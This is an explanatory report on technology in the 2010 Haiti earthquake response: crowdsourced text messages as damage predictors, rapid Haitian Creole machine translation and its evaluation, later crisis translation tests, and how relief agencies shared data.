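Even if many individual reports were mislabelled or misplaced, together they might still have shown which parts of the city the earthquake had hit hardest. That would have been valuable because most of the texts on the map arrived within two weeks, while experts and volunteers needed about two months to finish grading every building in the capital from aerial photographs.

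Staff of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which had helped to grade the buildings, tested the idea in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs* (Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann, 2012). They studied a square of Port-au-Prince, 9 km on each side, that contained 1,645 reports from the Ushahidi Haiti map and 161,281 buildings. About one in five of the buildings (33,796) had been graded from the photographs as very heavily damaged or destroyed. These grades were uncertain, since they matched inspections on the ground for only 61% of a sample of buildings, or 73% with broader grades.

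The researchers counted the badly damaged buildings around each report, for every radius up to 4.5 km. They compared the counts with what they would expect if reports and damage were unrelated, using a thousand random simulations to find the range that chance alone would produce.

Between about 1 km and 3.5 km from the reports, badly damaged buildings were more numerous than chance could explain. Within 1 km, the link between reports and damage was not significant. The researchers suggested this was because people had moved somewhere safer before texting. Undamaged buildings were also more numerous than expected between about 1 km and 3.5 km, although this link was much weaker.

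Corbane and colleagues then built a model in which each extra report within 2 km raises the expected density of badly damaged buildings by about 5%. Its map of the damage looks much like the real one. But they fitted the model to 1,000 buildings that the experts had already graded as badly damaged, so it could not have been ready before some of the grading was done. In a formal test, the real pattern of damage also fell outside the range that the model could produce. They acknowledged that this type of model is mathematically sound only when points are spaced apart, and theirs cluster.

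In a 2010 blog post, *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact*, Meier had already called the early results "rather stunning" and written that texts could predict the location and extent of damage "with surprisingly high accuracy". He also put the cost of the expert assessment in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but crossed this out after readers corrected him. One of the study's researchers commented that the photographs had cost about $1 million, and that the study had the more modest aim of seeing whether the pattern of texts could have helped to organise the damage assessment better.

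Another reader immediately saw the main problem, which is that the study might have found only that texts and damaged buildings are both more common where there are more people and buildings.

### The case for a plain map

Kristian Lum, a statistician working with Benetech, a non-profit that analyses human rights data, tested this in *Text me where the buildings are* (2011), a post on her own blog. She first rebuilt the data as closely as she could, with 1,651 texts and 33,153 damaged buildings, and got almost the same results. She then replaced the sample of damaged buildings with a random sample of all buildings. The texts clustered around these at similar distances, from about 1.5 to 3 km, and the model's map of buildings in general also looked right.

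Next she divided the city into a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each about 300 metres wide, and tested whether the number of texts in a square helped to predict the number of damaged buildings, once she accounted for how many buildings stood there. It did not. In her first version of the analysis, each extra text was associated with about 0.2% fewer damaged buildings. In the second, she allowed for proportionally more damage in crowded areas, and the effect was no longer significant. She found no sign of a link in the third.

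In *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*, Ball, Klingner and Lum advised looking for the most damaged buildings where there were the most buildings. They noted that most of the texts asked for food, water or medical help and did not report damage. In *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2*, they compared using the texts to locate damage with using children's shoe sizes to measure how well they read. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but shoe size is a poor test of reading.

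To illustrate the same point with invented numbers, suppose there are three districts and texts arrive from 5% of the buildings in each, damaged or not.

| District | Buildings | Damaged buildings | Share damaged | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 500 |
| Suburb | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 200 |
| Hillside | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 50 |

The number of texts correlates strongly with the number of damaged buildings, but only because districts with more buildings have more of both. The share of buildings damaged is lower in districts that send more texts, and the hillside, where the earthquake ruined most of the homes, sends the fewest. A coordinator with many search teams to place might reasonably start in the centre, but could have made the same decision from the building column. A coordinator who used the texts to find the worst-hit community would go to the wrong place.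 The texts would add information only if people sent more of them per building where the damage was worse.

Lum's analysis also has weaknesses. She acknowledged that her squares were much smaller than the distances at which the Commission's researchers had found a link, so her regressions could not rule that link out. Her test with a random sample of all buildings is stronger evidence on this point, because it used the researchers' own method at their own scale. She also ignored the similarity between neighbouring squares. Judging from the output she posted, the number of damaged buildings varied about 26 times more from square to square than her type of regression assumes. Allowing for that would make the margins of error roughly five times wider, and the negative effect in her first version could no longer be distinguished from zero. Ball and colleagues were therefore wrong to suggest that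 following the texts might lead slightly away from the damage. The analysis supports the simpler conclusion that the texts added little or nothing.

Meier responded with a sarcastic letter on his blog, *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech*. He complained that Benetech had attacked a study in blog posts instead of a peer-reviewed article and had used too simple a model. He wrote that a more elaborate one, a Tobit model, showed a positive link. Lum replied in the comments, through a colleague, Megan Price, that Tobit models are for continuous quantities, not counts of buildings. Price asked for a reference, and Meier referred her to the Commission's researchers and ended the exchange. Benetech had the stronger statistical argument. When the researchers' peer-reviewed article came out in 2012, it still listed the comparison with a Tobit model and the influence of building density as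 work to do.

Meier's practical objection is stronger. He agreed that a detailed map of buildings would be better than the texts, but asked what responders should do without one. Such maps are uncommon, and he wrote that Haiti's was slow and expensive to make. Lum's count of buildings appears to come from the same assessment of aerial photographs that the texts were supposed to speed up, so her alternative did not exist in the first week. Jim Fruchterman, Benetech's chief executive, suggested that good satellite images might be enough. The argument depends only on knowing where the city is dense, so a rough count of roofs from pictures taken before the earthquake would probably have worked. Neither side tried it.

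The texts also came too late. A commenter from MapAction, a charity that makes maps for disaster responders, liked the idea of using their overall pattern, but wrote that responders would need it within about 48 hours, along with government reports, news and aerial observation. The 4636 number opened about four days after the earthquake.

Fruchterman drew a distinction, which both sides could accept, between responding to individual texts and using them all to assess the whole city. Each text gives some true information about one place, like a call to the fire brigade, and someone should answer it. But the texts together are not a reliable picture of the city, because nobody chose the senders to represent everyone else. Statisticians call this a convenience sample. A proper survey also reaches only some people, but its designers know how they chose them and can estimate how far off the result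 might be, which nobody could do with the texts.

### Places that sent no messages

Ball and colleagues found several areas of Port-au-Prince with heavy damage but very few texts on the map. One was Saint Antoine, east of the National Palace, which looked much the same on the map as an undamaged neighbourhood.

A place that needs help may send no reports because the nearest mobile tower is down or nobody there has heard of the number. The worst-affected people may be dead, trapped, without a phone or unable to write. Researchers who tracked people's movements through phone records faced the same gaps. Flowminder's *The first use of mobile operator data for humanitarian operations* reports that phone use in Haiti was low or non-existent among children and the elderly, and lower among the poor than among the rich. The groups that used phones less are also ones that aid agencies particularly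 want to reach.

Gaps in phone access and in awareness of the 4636 number multiply. In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 households that have run out of water. In the first, 70% have a working phone, 30% of those have heard of 4636, and one in ten of those sends a text, which makes 21 messages. In the second, the tower is damaged, so only 5% can get a signal, and 10% of those have heard of the number. If one in ten of those sends a text, the second neighbourhood would send one message at most, and quite possibly none. A map of the messages would show a serious shortage in the first neighbourhood and little or nothing in the second.

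People whose addresses were vague or unfamiliar were also more likely to be missing from the public map, which took only reports with coordinates. The timing of reports on the map was misleading too, because 4636 had its busiest week after 23 January, while the students' output collapsed. Reports on the map fell away almost immediately after that date, which Corbane and colleagues linked to the end of the emergency period, as announced by the UN.

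A few text messages could represent the needs of many people. Three messages from different phones arrived at about the same time from around Diquini, near Carrefour, on the far side of Port-au-Prince from the airport. One sender said the area had received no aid. The road there was poor even before the earthquake, and the World Food Programme later reported that about 2,500 people were living in the area. If the three senders had had no phone signal, the map would have shown no reports from the area.

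Ball and colleagues expected gaps in reporting to be much worse in a war, because armed groups can stop people from reporting and the places with the fewest reports may be the most dangerous. In Haiti, whole neighbourhoods were missing from the reports even though nobody was trying to prevent people from texting. A coordinator looking at a blank area needed to know whether the phones there were working and whether people had heard of the number, and if that information wasn't available, someone had to go and look.

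## How was a Haitian Creole translation system built in five days, and who used it?

While volunteers abroad were translating text messages by hand, a team at Microsoft Research was building software to translate Haitian Creole automatically. On 19 January 2010, a week after the earthquake, a colleague involved in the aid effort emailed to ask whether this was possible. No machine translation system for the language was publicly available, and the team released one on 24 January. *Haitian Creole* (Lewis, 2010) gives the time taken as 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes. Lewis worked on the system, and most of what outsiders know about how the team built it comes from him and his employer.

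### How statistical machine translation works

The team used statistical machine translation, the main method at the time. Developers give a program parallel data, which are sentences paired with their translations, and the program estimates which words and phrases correspond, without the developers writing grammar rules.

| Haitian Creole | English |
|---|---|
| Mwen bezwen dlo | I need water |
| Mwen bezwen manje | I need food |
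| Nou bezwen dlo | We need water |

At first, the program treats *dlo* as equally likely to mean any of the English words it appears alongside. Because *dlo* and "water" both occur in the first and third pairs but not the second, the program raises the probability of that match. It does the same for the other words and repeats the calculation until the estimates barely change. It then collects longer matches, such as *mwen bezwen* with "I need", and records how often each one occurs.

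A second component, the language model, uses only English text, which is plentiful. It estimates how likely a string of English words is, so "I need water" scores higher than "I water need". To translate a new sentence, the system tries many combinations of its stored phrases and picks the one with the best combined score. It would translate *Nou bezwen manje* as "We need food", although that sentence isn't among the three pairs.

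For a Haitian Creole sentence *h*, the system looks for the English sentence *e* that maximizes P(*h* | *e*) × P(*e*). The first factor, the probability of *h* given *e*, comes from the parallel data. The second comes from the language model. Real systems add further scores and weight each score.

The method can't translate words missing from its data, and its estimates for rare words are poor. For this reason, the researcher Chris Quirk was "intrigued but skeptical" about the request, according to Chang's *Translator Fast-Tracks Haitian Creole*, an article written for Microsoft Research. He knew the software could turn parallel data into a working system within days, but only if there was enough data. Adding a language normally took the team weeks or months.

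### Finding the data

Nobody on the team spoke Haitian Creole or knew anything about its grammar or spelling. They had no text in the language either.

One of their first sources was Diplomat, a Carnegie Mellon University project from the late 1990s that aimed to build portable devices for translating speech. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. *Carnegie Mellon releases data on Haitian Creole* (2010), a university press release, reports that the researchers gave the US Army a Haitian Creole prototype. "As far as we know, nobody ever field-tested it," said Robert Frederking, who had helped to lead the project. But the university had kept the data, and after the earthquake it put them online with few restrictions. Frederking thought that nobody would ever make money from a Haitian Creole translator, which helps to explain why no company had built one.

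The other early source was the Bible. It is easy to use because verse numbers match across languages, but Lewis found the language stilted and archaic, especially in English. The team added the Haitian constitution and other government documents, many of them PDF files that developers had to clean up one at a time. Word lists came from websites such as haitisurf.com.

Within a couple of days the team had also found people who knew Haitian Creole. One was fluent and trained in linguistics, so he could answer questions about grammar and spelling. Others translated documents and corrected bad output. Several translation companies donated their employees' time.

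CrowdFlower later sent Microsoft copies of the Mission 4636 texts with the volunteers' English translations. Mission 4636 only moved to CrowdFlower's platform on 27–28 January, so these copies almost certainly went into updates of the system and not into its first version. A later section discusses whether the senders would have agreed to this use.

Bilingual speakers corrected the volunteers' translations before the team trained the system on them. One sender from Delmas 2 had asked for help with tents and food, but the volunteer translated the request as "help and food please", leaving out the tents. Lewis published only a handful of examples, too few to show how common such omissions were, but there is little other direct evidence about the quality of the volunteers' translations.

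### One word, several spellings

Haitian Creole only became common as a written language in the 20th century, which partly explains the inconsistent spelling the volunteers faced. Writers could attach a short form such as *m'* to the next word or leave a space, and text messages contained many other short forms.

| Short form | Full form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| m', 'm, m | mwen | I, me, my |
| edem | ede mwen | help me |
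| mandem | mande mwen | ask me |
| avèn | avèk nou | with us |

This variation is a serious problem for a statistical system with little data. If "I" appears 100 times, 40 times as *mwen* and 20 times in each of three other forms, the program treats these as four different words and has much less evidence about each. The problem is worse for longer phrases, because every phrase containing the word also splits into several versions.

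The team therefore wrote software that replaced the short forms with the full ones, both in the training data and in any text a user typed. This was safe in both directions of translation because the full forms are correct Haitian Creole, if a little formal.

Accents were harder. Many people write *mèsi* ("thank you") without its accent, as *mesi*. Text messages also often lost their accents on the way, so *fè* ("do" or "make") might arrive as "f?". For translation into English, the team removed all accents from the Haitian Creole text, which made *mèsi* and *mesi* the same word. Lewis knew of no pairs of words for which this would matter. Some pairs differ only in an accent, such as *se* ("is") and *sè* ("sister"), but the words around them usually make the meaning clear.

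The team could not also remove the accents for translation into Haitian Creole, because the system would then have misspelled every accented word, writing *mesi* for *mèsi*, for example. Most of the accents in the training data were correct, so the team left them in and accepted the inconsistencies.

The team was also exploring another idea that could only work for translating from Haitian Creole. Haitian Creole takes much of its vocabulary from French, so the researchers were converting French words into sounds and spelling the sounds in the Haitian Creole way. The French *docteur*, for example, should come out close to *doktè*, the Haitian Creole word for "doctor". Some of the resulting words would not exist. This is harmless when translating from Haitian Creole, since nobody will type them, but a system translating into Haitian Creole might use them.

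### What the test scores meant

Microsoft called the system experimental in its announcement. It acknowledged that new languages usually had to meet a higher standard of quality, and said it had decided to release this one early and improve it afterwards. The service was free. Microsoft built it into its Bing website and, that same afternoon, its chat software. Other developers could add it to their own programs, and one volunteer soon made a mobile app.

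Lewis later published scores for an updated version of the system, trained on about 150,000 pieces of text. On BLEU, an automatic measure, scaled here from 0 to 100, of how closely a machine translation matches a human one, it scored 29.89 into English and 18.30 into Haitian Creole. The test set contained 550 sentences from the Carnegie Mellon data and 36 text messages, so the scores mostly measured how well the system handled the kind of sentences it was trained on. When Lewis wrote, the team was still running a human evaluation and had no results to report.

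BLEU measures the proportion of single words in the machine translation that also appear in the human one, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four proportions and takes the fourth root. It then lowers the result if the machine translation is too short, since a system could otherwise score well by translating only the easy words.

Suppose that the human translation of a message is "We need water at Delmas 33 near the church", and that two systems produce these sentences:

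- We need water in Delmas 33 near the church
- We need water at Delmas 73 near the church

The first is a good translation, and the second would send a water truck to the wrong address. In both, 8 of 9 single words match, as do 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 runs of three and 2 of 6 runs of four, so both score about 60. BLEU penalizes a wrong address no more than a slightly different preposition, and the same would be true of a wrong dose of medicine.

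*Crisis MT* (Lewis, Munro and Vogel, 2011) quotes a volunteer in a UN-led earthquake simulation in Colombia who found that the software was translating neighbourhood names, such as Salitre, that it should have left unchanged.

BLEU is more useful as a rough guide to a system's overall quality. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of thumb from Google's documentation. A score of 10 to 19 means that it is hard to get the gist, 20 to 29 means that the gist is clear but the grammar has major errors, and 30 to 40 means that translations are understandable to good. By this scale, the 2010 system was close to understandable when translating into English, but a Haitian reading its translations from English might well have struggled to get the gist. This comparison is loose, because scores depend heavily on the language and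 the test sentences.

If this is roughly right, the system was better suited to helping foreigners read what Haitians wrote than to translating medical or safety instructions for Haitians. Yet Lewis had named medical and relief documents among the main things that needed translating.

### Who used it

People, not Microsoft's system, translated the texts sent to 4636, although the system came out while the texts were pouring in. Lewis and colleagues, who included Munro, wrote that the statistical systems "were not used directly" for the messages. In 2010, Lewis had described plans to use his system for first drafts, or to help software send each message to the right aid agency, but these were still under discussion. The volunteers' translations had helped the system more than it had helped them.

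Some volunteers used a simpler, dictionary-based translator that a member of Mission 4636 had built a couple of days before Microsoft's system came out. Lewis and colleagues described it as high in precision and low in coverage, meaning it was usually right about the words it contained but did not contain many. This suited people who already spoke Haitian Creole and only needed help with an occasional word. Google released its own statistical system several days after Microsoft's.

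To find out who was using Microsoft's system, Lewis and colleagues took a random sample of 200 of the many thousands of requests it received in the first couple of months and sorted them by hand into four groups: suspected relief work, common expressions, chat and unknown. About 5%, or some ten requests, seemed to be about relief.

Lewis and colleagues thought this figure was probably too low. Many of the requests were fragments, and they did not count a request as relief-related when its purpose was unclear. Some of the common expressions could also have come from aid workers. But with a sample of 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 9% through sampling error alone, and a request about medicine or water could have come from a worried relative or a developer testing an app. The logs therefore can't confirm their conclusion that the people who most needed the system were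 using it.

Even a generous estimate suggests modest use. If the system had received 10,000 requests in those two months, 5% would be 500, fewer than Mission 4636 received on a typical day after its first week. Lewis and colleagues argued that the share would have been much larger if the system had been connected to the text messages. That is surely true, but the connection would not have improved the translations.

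### Preparing for the next language

The 4636 messages became a standard test for researchers. WMT11's *Featured Translation Task* (2011), part of an annual workshop on machine translation, asked teams to translate them into English. The organisers provided 17,192 messages with translations for training. For the test, they planned to use 849 other messages in two versions, one as sent and one that editors had cleaned up, to see how much the messy spelling mattered. Nine systems took part. *CMU Haitian Creole-English Translation System for WMT 2011* (Hewavitharana, Bach and colleagues, 2011) describes the Carnegie Mellon entry, which also standardised the spelling. The organisers warned that they might not have removed all personal details from the messages and asked the teams to help find any that remained.

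The other training data came largely from the Bible, which supplied 850,000 words. The word counts for the messages and news articles in the organisers' list look too low. The list puts the messages at 35,000 words, or two each, although the messages set aside for development averaged about 17. With more realistic figures for both sources, the Bible still made up about half of all the words.

Lewis and colleagues knew that Haitian Creole had been an unusually easy case. Its words change little in form, whereas a single word in a Turkic or Inuit language can take so many forms that most would be missing from a small set of data. Haitian Creole also had an abandoned military project to draw on, which few languages have. In earlier exercises, research teams had been given a month to build tools for a language they did not know in advance. The five days it took for Haitian Creole are therefore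 a poor guide to how long another language would take.

Their answer was a "crisis cookbook", a set of English material that volunteers could translate as soon as a disaster struck somewhere with a poorly supported language. It would include:

- *Where There Is No Doctor*, a health manual that already existed in 75 languages
- the English side of Carnegie Mellon's medical phrases
- a Red Cross phrasebook for emergencies
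- messages from earlier disasters, with personal details removed
- words that kept recurring in Wikipedia articles about earthquakes or floods

The translations would help aid workers directly and serve as training data. The technical half of the proposal called for a microtasking platform already connected to Microsoft's and Google's systems, and a phone app that worked without an internet connection.

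The paper illustrates the plan with an earthquake in an invented country, Palladi. Volunteers start translating the cookbook on the second day, and the companies release their systems on the fourth. By the tenth day, the machine translations are good enough to go straight to aid agencies, while people work on the harder messages. The timetable assumes that plenty of speakers are available and that the companies are willing to help. It includes no way to check that the translations are good enough to send without a person reading them.

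In 2020, researchers and the charity Translators without Borders built something similar for COVID-19. Their collection, TICO-19, has about 3,000 sentences related to the pandemic, translated into 37 languages. Lewis took part, and some of the English sentences come from Carnegie Mellon's Haitian Creole data from the 1990s. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) found no comparable collections for other types of crisis, so people preparing for the next earthquake still have little to start from.

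### Haitian Creole since then

By 2024, Haitian Creole was no longer short of data. In *Kreyòl-MT*, Shurtz, Dabre and colleagues (2024) published 14.5 million sentences in Creole languages with translations, and a model that covered 41 of the languages. They already had so much Haitian Creole text that they didn't need to search for more. But they also described an earlier Haitian Creole model, trained mainly on religious text, that scored 68.0 on similar text and only 14.7 on text in the style of Wikipedia. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on.

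Robinson (2025), in *Take Shelter, Zanmi*, used about 1,200 of the 2010 text messages to test Google Translate and two open models: Kreyòl-MT, which he had also worked on, and Meta's NLLB-200, which covers about 200 languages. He tested each open model as released and again after further training on about 16,700 other messages from 2010.

| System | BLEU into English | BLEU into Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|
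| Kreyòl-MT, as released | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Kreyòl-MT, after training on the messages | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| NLLB-200, as released | 25.2 | 20.0 |
| NLLB-200, after training on the messages | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Google Translate | 34.1 | 28.1 |

Google's scores are only moderately higher than those of Microsoft's system in 2010, but Microsoft's system was tested mostly on tidy phrases and Google's on real messages, misspellings included, so progress has probably been much greater. However, researchers have had access to these messages since 2011, and if Google trained its system on them, its scores would be too high.

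Further training on messages from a real disaster improved both models in both directions, which supports one part of the cookbook idea. Kreyòl-MT's score for translation into English rose by nearly 11 points. The training and test messages came from the same disaster, though, so the training may help less with a flood in another part of Haiti, where people would mention different places and needs.

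Robinson also trained four copies of another model on different kinds of Haitian Creole text, with about 68,000 sentences for each. In translating the messages into English, the copy trained on the Bible scored only 0.6. The copies trained on modern religious writing and on mixed text scored 4.9 and 6.2, which are also useless in practice. In translating into Haitian Creole, the Bible copy scored 4.0, compared with 16.4 for modern religious writing and 13.9 for mixed text. Microsoft had little choice in January 2010, but its heavy use of the Bible probably helped less than one would expect from the number of words.

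Results were more encouraging when a proficient speaker of Haitian Creole rated 100 translations of English tweets about a hurricane from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced each one. Google averaged 4.55, between "errors require minor fixes" and native quality, and Kreyòl-MT averaged 3.85. Kreyòl-MT had particular trouble with names. Google Translate would very likely be far more useful in Haiti today than anything available in 2010, although this rests on one person's ratings of a system from about August 2024.

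Robinson left out large language models such as ChatGPT because earlier studies had found them weaker at translating languages with little data. Those studies are now old. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) provides more recent evidence, but only about open models, mostly of small and medium size. When asked to write short stories, most of them produced good English but no more than a few coherent sentences of Haitian Creole. Some of these models supposedly supported the language. The leading commercial models may do much better, but an aid agency that wanted to run a model offline on a laptop would probably choose one of the smaller ones.

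Researchers now also work on Creole translation through shared competitions. Five teams entered the first, but none submitted a Haitian Creole system (Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues, *Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation*, 2025). A second competition followed in 2026, with entries such as *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (2026), on Pacific Creoles.

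Data for the languages with the least support may already exist in archives. In 2011, Lewis and colleagues suggested using the material that linguists had collected over the years, and *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) describes software that extracts paired sentences from such documents. For 27 Creole languages with very little data, showing a language model some of these pairs as examples raised the average score for translation into the Creole from 16.9 to 35.7. The score is related to BLEU but also counts matching strings of letters. Unlike Microsoft's work on spelling in 2010, this method needed no language-specific adjustments.

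### Other languages with little data

In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues ran the best recent test of commercial systems in a crisis setting. They used TICO-19 to test Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 36 languages, but not Haitian Creole. They called a translation usable if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and passed a threshold on a second score. Four people rated samples of the English output, and their ratings suggested that a BLEU threshold of about 23 might be enough, which would move some borderline languages into the usable group.

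All the systems did well on languages such as Spanish and French. Of the languages that Translators without Borders had prioritized, many of them African, only about half had a fully usable system for translation into English, and only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation from English. Microsoft's system showed the same imbalance in 2010. It means that an agency can often understand what people are asking for without being able to reply reliably.

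Google Translate and Microsoft Translator usually did better on these languages than the language models. Some of the language models tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, and the researchers turned off reasoning on the newest OpenAI models, partly to save time and money. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

Some of the failures would not show up in an average score:

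- OpenAI's content filters, which are meant to block things like hate speech, withheld more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala.
- Asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script.
- GPT-4o and Claude sometimes repeated the same few words over and over when translating into Nigerian Fulfulde.
- Google's BLEU score for translation from Somali fell by 17 points between 2023 and 2025, and rose by 19 points by 2026.

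For Dinka, a language of South Sudan, Claude often responded that it could not translate the sentence reliably. This counted as a failure in the test, but in an emergency it would be much safer than a fluent, made-up translation. The researchers also found invented translations that were racist or violent.

A relief agency preparing for a disaster could have tested the Somali system in 2023, found it good and relied on it in 2025 without knowing that it had become much worse.

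Translation errors can also affect decisions about who gets help first. Ticona and Anastasopoulos wrote 100 disaster scenarios with the help of ChatGPT, translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200, and asked Meta's Llama 3.2 to rate their urgency. It rated a major gas leak as critical in English and Indonesian, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. The differences could come from the translations or from the rating model. Llama 3.2 is also a very small model that officially supports only eight languages, so these results are weak evidence about the larger models that a well-funded agency might use.

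They call the ratings of eight native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi consistent, in contrast to these results. That seems too generous. Two-thirds of the scenarios that people rated "very low" in English were rated "low" in translation. The difference is small, though, and nobody should expect human raters to agree completely either.

### Use in hospitals and weather warnings

There is less evidence about errors in real emergencies than about test scores, and the closest evidence comes from hospitals. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators checked AI and human translations of the instructions that patients take home, without knowing which were which, and counted the sections with errors that could affect a patient's care.

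| Language | AI translations | Professional translations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The AI's Spanish translations were as safe as a professional's, but almost every section of its Somali translations had a serious error. An agency that tried the AI only in Spanish would not have discovered this before using it in Somali.

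*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reported better results for Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Medical translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's output, though the researchers still advised human oversight. The results for Vietnamese may differ between the two studies because of the tools, the texts or the definition of a serious error. Neither study included Haitian Creole.

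The US National Weather Service has used AI to translate warnings. The Daily Climate's *U.S. pauses weather alerts translation*, which summarises a Washington Post report, describes how the service stopped when its contract with Lilt, an AI company, lapsed. The pause was unrelated to the quality of the translations. The service later resumed, and in January 2026 GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that it offered translated forecasts and warnings in five languages, but not yet across the whole country. The weather service had no plan setting out the project's goals or the resources needed.

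In a university news article, Yoksoulian (2026) names Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Samoan and French among the project's languages, but not Haitian Creole. Robinson had begun his study with Florida, where officials and the news media issue most hurricane warnings in English and Haitian residents who hear about a storm late may find the shops already empty.

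## How did responders share data, and where did they duplicate work?

Relief workers who shared a language still had trouble using each other's information. They exchanged most of it in meetings and documents, and their software could not combine it, so several agencies often collected the same facts.

The fullest account of the problem is the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Disaster Relief 2.0*, which John Crowley and Jennifer Chan published in March 2011. Their team interviewed 41 people, mostly from UN agencies, NGOs and volunteer groups, but no Haitian officials, so the account mainly covers how foreigners shared data with one another. OCHA was a partner in the work, and some of the researchers were active in the volunteer groups they studied.

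### Meetings, documents and portals

Arriving aid workers expected to find lists of health facilities, population figures and road maps, because the UN had been in Haiti for decades. Many of these files were on hard drives under the rubble, and many of the people who had kept them were dead or missing. Charlotte Lattimer of Save the Children recalled that no list of schools had survived.

Under the cluster system, each cluster was supposed to manage the data for its own sector, and OCHA was supposed to combine the data from all of them. Most clusters had one to three people handling information, many of whom also had another job. Each lead agency brought its own software, which often came from a commercial supplier and could rarely exchange data with the other agencies' software.

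Responders shared information mainly in face-to-face meetings, and then through minutes, slides and situation reports. To learn whether a hospital was treating more patients than the week before, someone had to find the old figure in one document and the new one in another, then type both into a spreadsheet. Agencies usually shared maps as pictures, so nobody could extract the locations. When staff left after a few weeks, their successors often started new spreadsheets with different columns.

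Language also excluded people. Brendan McDonald of OCHA said that most staff in the first month spoke no French and produced maps and documents in English, which he called a good way to exclude the national authorities. An NGO worker described the opposite problem at a cluster meeting that continued in French, without translation, after the government's representatives had left. The US military's representative spoke no French, and the military did not return to that cluster.

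Several websites were meant to help people who could not attend the meetings.

| Channel | Who ran it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual OSOCC | OCHA | Coordinating the arrival of search and rescue teams |
| ReliefWeb | OCHA | Publishing reports and maps |
| OneResponse | OCHA | Storing and sharing the clusters' data and documents |
| Google Groups | Individual clusters | Discussion and meeting notices |
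| All Partners Access Network | US Southern Command | Sharing images, maps and requests for information |

The American network had more than 1,800 registered users within three weeks, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network. It was a real change for the US military, which had often kept such material on classified systems, but it also gave people another place to look for information.

Field staff told Crowley and Chan's team that the portals did not work from the field. Gisli Olafsson, who led Iceland's search and rescue team, said that satellite data cost $6 to $8 per megabyte. One field worker was warned not to download a 17-megabyte map in case it slowed everyone else down. At Olafsson's prices, that map would have cost more than $100. The World Food Programme gave the UN's base at the airport about ten times the usual bandwidth for such operations, but demand grew even faster.

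Email was the main alternative, but responders received too much of it. Andrew Alspach of OCHA said his team was receiving one message a minute two weeks after the earthquake, or about 1,440 a day. Elsewhere, the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative gives the rate as one a second and also as more than 3,000 a day. One a second would be 86,400 a day, so that figure is almost certainly a mistake. Reading 3,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours. One or two people did nothing but sort the inbox, and mostly they could only forward messages to the cluster coordinators, who also had too much email.

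### Why outside data rarely got in

Volunteers abroad offered data that the clusters lacked, but the agencies had no procedure for accepting it. No one's job description included receiving files from volunteer groups, checking them and passing them to the right cluster. Many staff did not know that the new groups existed. Nigel Snoad, who worked with the UN's disaster assessment team, thought most information staff weren't frustrated by this because they didn't realise what they were missing.

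The data also came in the wrong form for clusters, which needed totals for each area and sector to decide how to spend millions of dollars. The volunteers mostly had separate reports about separate places, and Alspach said that making these usable took a great deal of work. His colleague Andrej Verity told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he was working 18 to 20 hours a day when someone sent him a link to the Ushahidi map. He saw "a bunch of red circles" and got nothing from it.

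A better map might not have helped Verity much, because he had no time to learn a new tool. Outside help worked best when someone in Haiti asked for something specific. At midnight on the fifth day, Olafsson's team learned that it had to leave for Léogâne at 5 a.m. In earlier disasters, the team would have stayed up to plan. This time Olafsson asked volunteers in Iceland for maps, likely rescue sites, coordinates and local contacts, and went to sleep. By 4 a.m. he had a two-megabyte document, which he printed as a ten-page leaflet for his squad leaders. The volunteers found everything with Google Earth and ordinary web searches.

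Five interviewees filled the same role informally at the airport base, walking from tent to tent and asking what people couldn't do. Eric Rasmussen, a physician with InSTEDD, heard that a hospital was short of intravenous fluid, called the American hospital ship, and got a pallet of the fluid. When people like him went home, the arrangements they had made sometimes ended.

### How OpenStreetMap became the common base map

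Almost all responders needed a street map, but few had a usable one. Much of the existing data was out of date, lacked detail or came in formats that mapping software could not read. OpenStreetMap had only part of the road network, and the other large web maps had even less.

About 26 hours after the earthquake, the satellite company GeoEye and Google released detailed images of the area. DigitalGlobe soon followed. The companies required only credit, whereas such images usually come with limits on copying them and making new maps from them. OpenStreetMap's volunteers could therefore trace roads and buildings from the images and give the results away. They also used old maps, including some from the CIA.

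Crowley told the Harvard Gazette, in *Tapping the ‘information fire hose’*, that 640 people made 1.4 million edits to OpenStreetMap in two and a half weeks. *From Crowdsourced Mapping to Community Mapping*, by Soden and Palen, cites an analysis that found close to 600 contributors in the first month, most of whom had contributed before the earthquake. Soden had served on the board of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which grew out of this work, and took part in some of the events the paper describes.

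OpenStreetMap and Google's Map Maker both let the public draw roads. *Collaborative damage mapping for emergency response* (Kerle and Hoffman, 2013) contrasts OpenStreetMap's open licence with Google's ownership of the Map Maker data. A street that someone added to one map did not appear on the other, so volunteers could easily draw it twice.

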